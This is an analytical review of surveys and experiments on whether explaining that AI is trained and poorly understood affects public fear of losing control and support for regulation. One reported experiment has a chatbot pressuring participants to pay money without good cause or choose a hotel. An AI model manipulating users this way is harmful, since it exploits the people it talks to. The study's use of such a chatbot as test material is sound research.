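If some people oppose rules because they think experts have AI under control, people who trust developers more should support regulation less. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tested something close to this with a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. One question asked whether people trusted that an AI's creators "can control all current and future versions of the AI". This is closer to Ruthenis's second claim than most poll questions about control, because it asks what people think is true.

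The paper's average for this question, 4.84, looks like a copying error, since it repeats the figure for a question about government. The question was one of three in an index of trust in the AI industry. The index averaged 3.34 and the other two questions averaged 3.42 and 3.19, so this one must have averaged 3 × 3.34 − 3.42 − 3.19 = 3.41. "No" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, so people who answered no must have outnumbered those who answered yes by about 20 percentage points. In the year Ruthenis wrote, Americans were more likely to doubt that developers could control AI than to trust that they could. But the question covered "all current and future versions", so someone could answer no without being worried about ChatGPT.

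Bullock and colleagues related the index to two measures of support. One covered campaigns and government regulation to slow AI down. The other covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentient AI. In the table, −0.27 means that support is 0.27 standard deviations lower when trust is one standard deviation higher, with the other items in the analysis held constant, including characteristics such as age and politics.

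| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with perceived risk held constant | Bans | Bans, with perceived risk held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI industry | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government on AI | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

People who trusted the industry were less likely to support slowing AI down. Holding perceived risk constant removes about half of that association, and all of the association between trust and support for bans. We'd expect this from Ruthenis's argument that trust in developers makes people worry less, and that people who worry less want fewer rules. We'd also expect it if people who already consider AI harmless are more willing to trust the companies that make it. The trust index combines the question about control with questions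 about trust in companies and whether creators put safety before profits, and there is no separate result for control.

The result also seems to depend on what "regulation" means. Lundgren and Tallberg found no reliable relationship between trusting technology firms and agreeing that AI requires regulation. If anything, people who trusted the firms agreed slightly more. The two findings are compatible, because a person who trusts AI companies can favour safety standards and oppose slowing the companies down.

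### Do people think rules would be futile?

Someone who thinks AI can't be controlled may see no point in regulating it. Bullock and colleagues asked whether governments have the power to regulate the development of AI. The average answer was 4.84 on the same scale, which means that people who answered yes outnumbered those who answered no by about 28 points. So only a minority in 2023 thought governments lacked this power. But a person could think governments have it without thinking AI itself can be controlled. They might believe that no engineer could control a superhuman system, but that a government could easily stop one from being built by closing the data centre.

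People who doubted governments' ability to regulate AI seem to have been less supportive of regulation. The table's measure of trust in government includes two questions about whether governments can regulate AI effectively. When Bullock and colleagues replaced that measure with a single question about trusting governments, the association with support for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09. So the two questions about regulating effectively probably accounted for a good part of the original association.

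Before any adjustment, however, the measure that includes power was almost uncorrelated with support for slowing AI (−0.05), and the single question about trust was negatively correlated with it (−0.28). People who trusted governments on AI also tended to trust AI companies, and so were less supportive of slowing AI overall. Trust in government goes with more support only when we compare people who do not differ in how much they trust companies or AI systems. In the seven-country survey, trust in government had no clear relationship with support for regulation.

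### Would people still blame the company?

Some people want regulation because they think companies choose what their AI systems do. Campaigners who explain that a system's behaviour came from training might weaken this reason for regulation if listeners conclude that the company isn't to blame.

Philosophers have argued about whether developers are responsible for harm done by their neural networks. *Mele's Digital Zygote* sets out the argument from negligence. Developers control a network's design and training, so when it does foreseeable harm, they are at fault for not taking precautions. But developers often can't foresee what a trained network will do. The paper also considers an argument that avoids this problem, that developers deserve blame if they fall short of accepted standards for training and testing. This argument could lead someone to support regulation, because if nobody can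 predict a system's individual answers, rules about how companies train and test it are more useful than rules about particular answers.

Experiments suggest that people tend to hold humans responsible when an AI system causes harm. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged cases of such harm, including some in which a patient died. They gave the system less responsibility for what should happen in future (an average rating of 3.27) than its developer (4.33) or its user (4.93). They blamed the developer more when the system discriminated than when it was opaque, or when it was explainable and didn't discriminate. Opacity may therefore slightly reduce blame for the developer, because people can't see the evidence that would make them angry.

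*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared how participants from the United States, Japan and Germany assigned responsibility to a human-robot team and to a team of two humans in a military setting. Participants held the two teams about equally responsible. They also held the robots themselves responsible, which many philosophers consider a mistake.

However, people who come to see a chatbot as a sort of person rather than a program might shift some of the blame for what it does from the company to the chatbot. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI system more when they think it has a mind, and Americans have increasingly compared AI to people. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports that people who delegate a decision to a machine may escape some of the punishment they would otherwise receive, though this finding is about the machine's users, not its developers.

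None of the four experiments compares learned behaviour with hand-written behaviour. Researchers could make this comparison directly by describing the same harm to two groups, telling one that programmers wrote the rule responsible and the other that the system learned it from data, and asking both what the company owes the victim. The first group would probably be angrier about the company's intentions, but the second might want rules about testing just as much.

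### Knowing more about AI

Ruthenis's argument also implies that people who know little about AI are calmer than they should be. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found nearly the opposite. In one of their studies, 1,000 people recruited online took a 17-question test of AI literacy and rated four fears about AI, including that it will turn against humans, on a seven-point scale. Each additional correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear on average.

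The people who knew less were more open to using AI, even though they feared it more and thought it less capable. Tully and colleagues attribute this to their seeing AI as magical. People with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and felt more awe, and this statistically accounted for their greater interest. People who see AI this way probably don't think of it as following rules a programmer wrote. When a task didn't seem to need human qualities such as a sense of humour, the more knowledgeable people were keener on AI.

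The finding about use is narrower than the original paper's title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study that asked 401 people which AI tools they had used in the past six months. For image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps, the predicted chance of never having used a given tool rose from 50% among people with very low AI literacy to 82% among those with very high AI literacy. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, and whether that difference was statistically significant depended on which other characteristics the analysis adjusted for. People who want to use AI can also support rules for it, as the optimists in the Annenberg survey show.

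In the seven-country survey, people who knew more about AI were slightly more supportive of regulation. Those who answered all three quiz questions correctly (23% of the sample) scored 0.26 points higher on the seven-point scale than everyone else. By comparison, highly educated people scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated. In the quiz, people had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence. None of the questions tested whether people knew how AI is made, such as whether Anthropic's programmers write Claude's answers.

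Knowing more about AI doesn't appear to shift people's views in one direction. More knowledgeable people seem to be less afraid of AI in one study and more supportive of regulating it in another, while in Bryson Gillette's survey they were more worried about losing control. Differences in the tests and samples could explain some of this. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier surveys, suggests another reason. People who understand more about AI are often more optimistic in general but can be more concerned about certain risks or uses. Similarly, *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that people with a better understanding of AI ethics considered the uses of AI described in the study slightly less acceptable.

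### Which belief came first?

A correlation has no direction, and the German figures make this easy to see. Among people who wanted a stricter EU law, 59.8% strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable. Overall, 31.8% wanted a stricter law and 39.8% had the strong fear. Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability around, then gives the share of strongly fearful people who wanted a stricter law:

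0.598 × 0.318 / 0.398 = 0.478

This is the 48% in the earlier table. Both numbers describe the same answers from the same people, though one could be read as showing that fear leads people to want stricter rules, and the other as showing the reverse.

The arrows in the Bayesian network don't establish which opinions cause which. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from opinions about AI to age, and a program chose among the rest by how well they fitted the data. Often an arrow fits the data equally well in either direction. The paper describes fear as partly driven by the perception that regulation is too weak and, a few lines later, as shaping opinions of the EU law.

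People who fear that AI will escape control may decide that the law is too weak. Alternatively, people who distrust big technology companies, and want them regulated for that reason, may agree that AI could become uncontrollable because it supports what they already think. A general dislike of AI could also produce both the fear and the wish for stricter rules, in which case reducing the fear wouldn't change support for regulation. Consistent with this, in the German model, 64% of people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier strongly feared losing control of AI, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed.

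Measuring beliefs and support for regulation in the same survey also makes it harder to tell how they are related, because someone in a gloomy mood may answer every question negatively. Bullock and colleagues checked for this and found that a single factor accounted for 37% of the variation in their main measures, below the usual warning level of 50%. They acknowledge that such checks can't rule the problem out and that their data can't establish causes. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied their proposals and found that aiming at safety makes a proposal more popular. But they didn't randomly vary how risky people thought AI was, so their experiment can't show whether that belief affects support for regulation.

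Researchers could interview the same people several times to see whether those who come to doubt that AI is controllable later become more supportive of rules. A more convincing approach is to explain AI to a randomly chosen group and compare their views with everyone else's.

### How much could support rise?

Searchlight's survey supplies one real number for estimating how much a perfect explanation could add. Suppose that 60% of the 33% who think programmers wrote the rules support regulation, compared with 70% of everyone else. The 60% and 70% are invented. Overall support is then:

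0.33 × 0.60 + 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.667

Suppose a campaign corrected everyone who holds the mistaken belief, and they became as supportive as other people. Support would rise by 3.3 percentage points, to 70%. That is the most that closing the gap could achieve, because it assumes that the belief causes the whole gap and that the campaign convinces everyone. If it convinced half of them, the gain would be about 1.7 points.

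People who think AI is programmed could instead be more supportive of regulation than everyone else, because they hold companies responsible for every answer. If, say, 75% of them support it, overall support would drop by about 1.7 points if their support fell to everyone else's level.

How much an explanation of AI could raise support for regulation depends on the question asked. In Germany, 90% already wanted legal requirements, so an explanation could have added at most 10 points. There is somewhat more room in the United States, where Searchlight found that 67% fear too little regulation and 12% fear too much. There is still more room for stronger measures, since support for slowing AI down and for bans averaged about 4.8 and 4.7 out of 7 in the survey by Bullock and colleagues, not far above the midpoint. An explanation could also make people care more about a policy they already support,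 which might matter to a politician but wouldn't change the percentage who support it.

A gain of 3.3 points would also be hard to detect. A common rule of thumb is that comparing two groups requires about 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*² people in each, where *p* is the level of support and *d* is the difference to be detected. With support at 66.7% and a difference of 3.3 points, each group would need about 3,300 people, more than twice Forsa's entire German sample.

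## Experiments that explain to people how AI works

Several teams ran experiments between late 2024 and 2026, mostly with Americans, to test how explaining AI affects people's opinions, since surveys can't show that effect. The explanations tended to make people feel better informed and sometimes made them a little more careful, but didn't make them dislike AI. None of the experiments with published results included questions about regulation, and only one included questions about losing control of AI.

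Nobody seems to have run the most direct comparison, in which one group hears that programmers wrote an AI system's behaviour and another hears that the system learned it from data.

### A video about learning from data

The nearest substitute is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Allison Chen and colleagues. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults to four groups of just under 120 people each. Three groups each watched a different short video about language models, and the fourth watched no video. They recruited participants through Prolific and excluded anyone who worked in computing, had studied it, or claimed more than a basic knowledge of AI.

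All three videos had the same introduction, and in each one the narrator explained that earlier chatbots followed rules, whereas current models have learned from countless conversations and essays. So every viewer heard a short correction of the belief that AI is programmed. The rest of the video depended on the group:

- The "machines" video explained how a model predicts the next word. Its example was a sentence about going somewhere in summer, which a model might finish with "beach" or "mountains".
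- The "tools" video listed things that models are good for and gave tips on writing requests.
- The "companions" video described models as "social and intelligent beings" that show empathy and get to know their users.

Afterwards everyone rated language models on 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). They also answered a few questions about trust, confidence and their feelings towards the models.

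All the viewers had heard that AI learns from data, so comparing them with the people who saw no video is the best way to see the effect of that lesson. Ratings of mental capacities differed very little, averaging 2.51 among viewers and 2.44 among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. The few minutes of information did make viewers more confident in their ratings, at 4.95 compared with 4.47 on another seven-point scale.

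The narrator's portrayal of the models made more difference. People who watched the companions video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups combined. They rated the models higher on thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and emotion (2.15 against 1.62), but no higher on bodily capacities. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video referred to.

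The machines video is the most relevant to Ruthenis's argument because it contained the fullest account of how a model works. Its viewers liked language models more than people who saw no video did, with average ratings of 4.98 and 4.48, where 7 is extremely positive. If learning how a model works worried people, viewers should have liked the models less. Viewers were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70), and their trust in its output did not reliably differ from that of people who saw no video.

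The result on feelings is not very strong. Chance alone would produce differences this large among the four groups about 3% of the time (*p* = 0.030). But this was one of five secondary questions, and with five independent questions the chance of at least one such fluke is about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵). It would be safer to conclude only that the video didn't put people off.

The script probably explains why. The narrator compared the model's handling of context to the way a person notices clues in a sentence, and made the process sound orderly and well understood. The narrator never mentioned that developers only partly understand what happens inside a model, so viewers could still find the explanation reassuring.

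The comprehension question, which offered strict rules as a wrong answer, can't show whether the video corrected anyone. The researchers asked it only once, and only of people who had watched the machines video, so those who answered correctly may have already known the answer. If the no-video group had also answered it, the experiment would have shown how far a five-minute explanation reduces the belief that AI is programmed.

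### Students who trained a model themselves

Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, tried a more hands-on explanation with 162 first-year students at a Finnish university. The students were taking a compulsory introduction to computing, which had not yet covered machine learning. For homework, they trained a small language model in a web browser. They chose a model size and some text, such as Shakespeare or children's stories, then watched the model train. One of the available models has 4 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model has. An untrained model produces random characters, but after a few minutes of training its output begins to look like language.

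Before and after the homework, the students explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce text that is wrong or makes no sense. Pope and Tedre sorted the explanations into categories. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated English results into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. Mentions of the training data as a cause rose from 20 to 62, or from 13% of students to 38%.

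Pope and Tedre checked the rise with a test designed for two separate groups of people, although the same students answered both times. A test for repeated answers looks only at the students who switched. In the least favourable case, all 20 students who blamed the training data at first then stopped doing so, and 62 others started. The test statistic would then be:

(62 − 20)² / (62 + 20) ≈ 21.5

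Chance produces a value above 10.8 less than once in a thousand times, so the students' explanations really did change.

It's harder to say how much of the change the homework caused, because there was no comparison group. During the week of the exercise, students could have read about language models or discussed the question with each other. Taking the first test may have made them curious. They had also just done an assignment on choosing datasets, so they could guess what answer their teachers hoped for. A second group that spent the week writing prompts for ChatGPT would have shown how many students change their explanations without the homework.

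The homework probably caused a good part of it. Many students wrote afterwards that the training data was too small or the training too short, which were the problems they had seen on their own screens. But these problems don't explain ChatGPT's mistakes very well, since its developer trained it on an enormous amount of text and it still makes things up. Some students may have replaced a wrong explanation with one that is mainly true of toy models.

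The experiment also provides little evidence about the belief that AI is programmed. Pope and Tedre name no category for the explanation that programmers wrote faulty rules, even before the homework. Students starting a computing course may already know that AI doesn't work this way. The question was also about errors, and someone who thinks programmers wrote the rules for composing sentences could still blame a failed web search for a particular wrong answer.

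### Do people use AI more carefully?

Allison Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Everyone answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. They had help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Independently of that, half contained a contradiction, such as saying that diving is possible and then that the authorities have banned it.

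Overall, the videos made no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups. People agreed with Theta less often when its answer contradicted itself, and this drop was larger among those who had watched the machines video. That group agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the contradictory ones, a drop of 30 percentage points, compared with about 23 points across the whole sample.

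This is a modest but useful effect. Knowing that a model builds sentences by predicting words may prompt people to check whether the sentences contradict each other. It didn't help them notice answers that were consistent but wrong. That is unsurprising, because the researchers had picked questions that few people know the answers to.

Using Theta also weakened some of the videos' effects. Among people who had watched the companions video, those who rated the mental capacities after the questions gave lower scores for thinking than those who rated them first (5.41 against 5.83). The tools group showed a similar gap. If a few minutes with a fallible chatbot can undo part of a video's effect, that effect might not last long among people who use chatbots every day.

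In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave people a much more thorough explanation. In December 2025, 274 US adults either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The players first predicted the next token, then imitated sample answers to questions, and finally picked which of two acceptable answers a reward system would favour. Wrong choices raised their error score, as in real training.

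The players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on a scale that runs up to 70, while the people who had watched the video rated theirs at 51.4. Such self-ratings tend to match test results poorly.

Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the people who watched the history video. The researchers suggest that trust fell because both activities covered AI's limitations. If they are right, hearing about limitations lowers trust, and learning how training works has little further effect. The results for the machines video would also fit this explanation, since its narrator said little about what models get wrong and its viewers trusted models about as much as people who had seen no video.

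Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to charity, give money without any good cause, or choose a particular hotel. The players had 42% lower odds of going along with it than the people who had watched the history video. In the scenario without a good cause, 32% of the video group agreed to pay. If the same reduction applied there, about 22% of the players would have agreed. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 4% to 65%. Participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

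Fan and colleagues' game taught players about persuasion as well as training, so the results don't establish that understanding training makes people harder to manipulate. Players saw examples of manipulation, produced persuasive messages about losing weight and learned how models use emotional appeals, any of which could have put them on their guard without the lesson about training. The game also seemed to reduce persuasion in the charity scenario, so it may have made people warier in general rather than better at spotting a swindle.

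Information about a particular system's training may be more useful than a general lesson. In five studies with over 1,000 participants, Antonicelli, Balagué and Safra (2026) told people how much data an algorithm had trained on and how good the data was. This made people's impressions of the algorithm's reliability more accurate. Once they know about the data, people apparently find it natural that a system with more and better data should do better.

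### Does it matter if people describe AI as human?

Critics often complain that phrases such as "the AI thinks" mislead the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 US adults between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles. The researchers excluded people with a background in computer science and anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right.

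Some participants read a packet about language models, and others read one about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. Each packet came in two versions. One version of the language-model packet stated that "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version stated that "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, mainly so the researchers could check that reading can change opinions at all.

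It can, since that fifth group came to see AI's effect on society much less favourably. But human-like language made hardly any difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be under two hypotheses. For the questions about losing control of AI, the results were about seven times as probable if the language had no effect as if it had one. The ratios ranged from 6.4 to 7.3 for how people divided responsibility for harm among an AI system's user, its developer and the system itself. These ratios are based on the combined results for the two technologies. For language models alone, the result on control was inconclusive, with a ratio of only about two.

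*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports, by contrast, that describing an AI system as the one doing things changes whom people hold responsible. The two findings may be compatible. Hou and colleagues varied the language in the articles and then had everyone judge the same scenarios, such as a restaurant chatbot that gets the opening hours wrong. The wording of an article about AI in general may not affect how people judge a specific case, even if the wording of the case itself would.

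The two teams' results on human-likeness are also compatible. The companions video used human verbs, but its narrator also claimed that models show compassion and understand their users, and viewers partly believed it. Hou and colleagues changed the verbs and kept the claims the same. So a campaigner who wants to correct people's picture of AI should probably worry less about whether "learns" sounds too human and more about the claims in the rest of the explanation.

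### Reading that nobody fully understands AI

The packets also allow a rough test of Ruthenis's second claim, although Hou and colleagues didn't design them for that. Both versions of the language-model packet included a magazine article on how researchers can't fully explain these models, while the recommendation packets had no such article. The article described a team that discovered a new phenomenon after accidentally leaving a model training for far longer than intended. It also described how researchers study very large models much as they would study something in nature.

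The table shows average agreement with three statements about losing control of AI, on a five-point scale where a higher score means more concern.

| Packet | People | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
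| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Catastrophic risks | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Only comparisons between groups are meaningful, because the researchers used different statements before and after. The first set was easy to agree with and included the statement that people may come to rely too much on AI. The second was more extreme and included the statement that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off. The apparent fall in concern in every group is therefore misleading.

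All the groups started out almost equally concerned. Afterwards, average concern was about 2.85 among people who had read about language models and about 2.47 among people who had read about recommendation systems. With more than 300 people on each side, this 0.38-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also nearly two-thirds as large as the gap between people who had read about recommendation systems and people who had read about catastrophe.

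This is the best experimental evidence so far that learning how little anyone understands AI makes people doubt that it will stay under control, but it isn't very good evidence. One of the three later statements was that AI systems may increasingly act in ways "not fully understood by anyone", which nearly repeats the article. That statement alone could account for the gap only if agreement with it was more than a full point higher, a large difference on a five-point scale. The subject of the packets is a bigger problem. Someone who has just read seven pages about film recommendations may picture those when asked whether people could turn AI off, and find the question silly. A packet about language models without the magazine article would have separated the effect of the article from the effect of the subject.

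The question about AI's overall effect on society was the same both times. People who had read about language models became 0.13 points more positive in both versions, while those who had read about catastrophe became 0.40 points more negative. The small rise could partly reflect another article in the packet, an OpenAI announcement of a model that performed about as well as PhD students on hard science tests. Still, passing a test on material about how poorly researchers understand these models didn't make the readers think worse of AI.

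That is some evidence against Ruthenis's third claim, that people who learned the truth would worry more. People may become less sure that anyone can control AI but remain just as pleased to have it. The machines video had a similar result with a different explanation.

### Getting as far as regulation

Two newer experiments deal with policy, though neither seems to test what Ruthenis had in mind. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, assigns people to one of three video conditions and measures their support for AI-specific regulation. It also measures their expectations about jobs and their views on redistribution and taxes on capital, so the videos are probably about AI's effect on the economy rather than how developers make it.

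*Translating AI literacy into public participation in AI policy*, on the programme of an April 2026 conference, describes a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults on whether AI literacy makes people more likely to take part in AI policy. A rise in participation wouldn't show which way their opinions had moved, because people can take part to demand more rules or fewer.

Experiments on how to talk about AI also can't measure the effect of an explanation if every group reads it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that its researchers, who study how to communicate about social issues, found that the public had a poor grasp of what AI is and how it works. Before their main experiments, they therefore surveyed 250 people to arrive at one accurate definition they could use throughout, which is sensible when the aim is to compare messages.

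A proper test would also need to find out what people infer from the idea that AI is programmed. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, participants explained how much control and responsibility they thought chatbots have. About 39% of the answers described AI as mere code that can't act. One person wrote, "Chatbots are just programmed, they do not have any power or control". Another 31% said that the humans behind the AI have control. Believing that a chatbot can't act is a reason not to fear it, whereas believing that humans control it could be a reason to regulate the company behind it.

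Researchers could test the whole argument with four groups. The first would read that programmers wrote rules for a chatbot's behaviour, and the second that the chatbot learned its behaviour from data. The third would read the second group's text plus a paragraph on what developers can't explain or predict, and the fourth would read nothing about AI. Everyone would then say whether they think the developer can steer, correct and switch off the system, how worried they are, and whether they support particular regulations, such as safety tests before release. If the third group's answers differed from the second's, the cause would be the news that experts don't fully understand AI, not the fact that it learns.

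The experiment would work best among people who start out thinking that AI is programmed, since the others have less to learn. Suppose, with the same invented figures as before, that 60% of them support a rule and that a perfect explanation would raise this to 70%. The rule of thumb for comparing two groups then gives:

16 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² ≈ 364 people in each group

About a third of Searchlight's respondents thought programmers had written the rules, so researchers would have to question roughly 1,100 people to find enough who believe this for each group. They should ask about the belief a few weeks beforehand, so that the question doesn't give away the purpose of the experiment. With groups of just under 120, as in the first video experiment, they could reliably detect only changes of about 18 percentage points or more.

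## Tests of messages about AI risk and regulation

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the closest evidence comes from tests of arguments that campaigners and researchers hope will persuade people. Most of the teams behind these tests want the public to take AI risk more seriously, and several were looking for the most effective message. Only some of the teams asked about regulation.

### The black box argument

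AI Impacts tested an argument very close to Ruthenis's. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set it out in four steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction):

1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works.
2. Developers make today's AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a random system towards the behaviour they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms that the finished system uses.
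3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects.
4. If such systems are powerful, those effects could be catastrophic.

The second step is a short explanation of how AI is trained. It would correct readers who thought programmers wrote AI's behaviour and give them a reason to worry.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four surveys of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. The group ran the surveys mainly out of curiosity and calls them "small and scrappy". None of the questions were about regulation.

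In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points), and the estimates averaged 24%. The black box argument was among the weakest at raising estimates, as AI Impacts had expected. The strongest arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or very fast change, followed by arguments that present AI as a rival species or a hostile agent.

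Taken at face value, this is bad news for Ruthenis's slogan "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes". But only about 45 people read each argument, which is too few to rank them. To see why, count each person who raised their estimate as +1, each who lowered it as −1 and everyone else as 0. The average is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, a net 5 points upwards. The standard error for one argument, which measures how far chance typically moves its result, is:

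√((0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05²) / 45) ≈ 0.088

That is nearly 9 points, while the average effect was 5. If all eleven arguments had worked equally well, chance alone would typically have put the best at about +19 points and the worst at about −9. AI Impacts would have needed about 560 readers per argument to reliably detect a real difference of 10 points between two arguments, which is almost as many as took part in all four surveys combined.

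Even the overall rise is uncertain. About 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and 175 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. People who gave their estimates on a slider changed them more in both directions than the others did, perhaps because they couldn't find their first number again.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. The survey introduced it like the others, as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was third worst at raising risk estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that it was simply quite a good argument about music. People can find a message compelling without becoming more worried about AI. For example, one participant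 rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

### When people hear the other side

In the first round of the survey, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 times. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in a later round, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments are the most likely cause of the difference, but participants weren't randomly assigned to see them, so something else may also have differed between rounds.

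Grace and colleagues give, on their wiki, two counterarguments to the black box argument. The first is the comparison with drugs that Ruthenis's commenters also made. The second is that the argument suggests AI is unusually risky without showing how large the risk is. Both are easy to make in a debate, so the black box argument could persuade fewer people in a campaign that opponents answer than in a test where nobody does.

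A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested something similar at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered a survey both before and after the event. It asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

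A third of the 89 raised their estimates and 7% lowered them. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the topic.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Kept it the same | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

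Newcomers changed their views most, as Ruthenis would expect, and Kestin's objections didn't reverse the effect, perhaps because Soares could answer them. But the audience was friendly. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, and the median estimate was around 50%. People who disliked the talk may also have skipped the second survey. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, which acknowledges that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers.

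### "Grown, not built"

Nobody seems to have tested the phrase "grown, not built" separately. The closest 2026 test is the Harvard event, because the book devotes a chapter to the idea. But the audience heard an hour of argument about extinction, and any part of it could have changed their minds.

A direct test would give two groups the same account of training but include the gardening metaphor for only one group. The metaphor might not add much, since Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording hardly changed people's opinions when the facts stayed the same. That finding may not apply here, though, because "grown" suggests a plant rather than a person. It would be more useful to test the claim behind the metaphor, that developers don't fully understand what they have made, because people may assume that whoever grows an AI system knows exactly what they are doing.

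The FrameWorks Institute tested wording that emphasizes the human role in AI. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, saying that AI isn't conscious, and explaining that people choose the data, design the system and interpret the results. One of its sample messages begins, "Behind every AI process, there are humans responsible for making it work."

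In FrameWorks' interviews, some participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could take over seemed reassured to hear that it isn't conscious. They began to talk about AI as a technology that people can control. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants people to think about bias and discrimination instead of takeover, and to see that policy can change how companies and governments use AI.

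FrameWorks wants people to support regulation because humans are involved at every stage, which is nearly the reverse of Ruthenis's plan to win support by saying that nobody is fully in control. The FrameWorks message seems better suited to rules about how the police or insurers use AI, and Ruthenis's to limits on developing more powerful systems. The FrameWorks message is accurate about what developers choose, but it leaves out how little they understand of the result, so a listener could easily conclude that an engineer can find the bias in a model and delete it.

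FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) details the survey experiments. In three rounds, 7,867 American adults read either a short message, shown for at least 30 seconds, or nothing. The explanation of human involvement made people less likely to think that AI can function without humans. That comparison is fairly strong, whereas the interviews that reassured people had no comparison group. But the experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, starting before ChatGPT existed, and AI agents may since have made it harder to believe that AI always needs humans.

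### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study for a BlueDot Impact course in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. The reading took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about such risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation, including 32% who said "much more".

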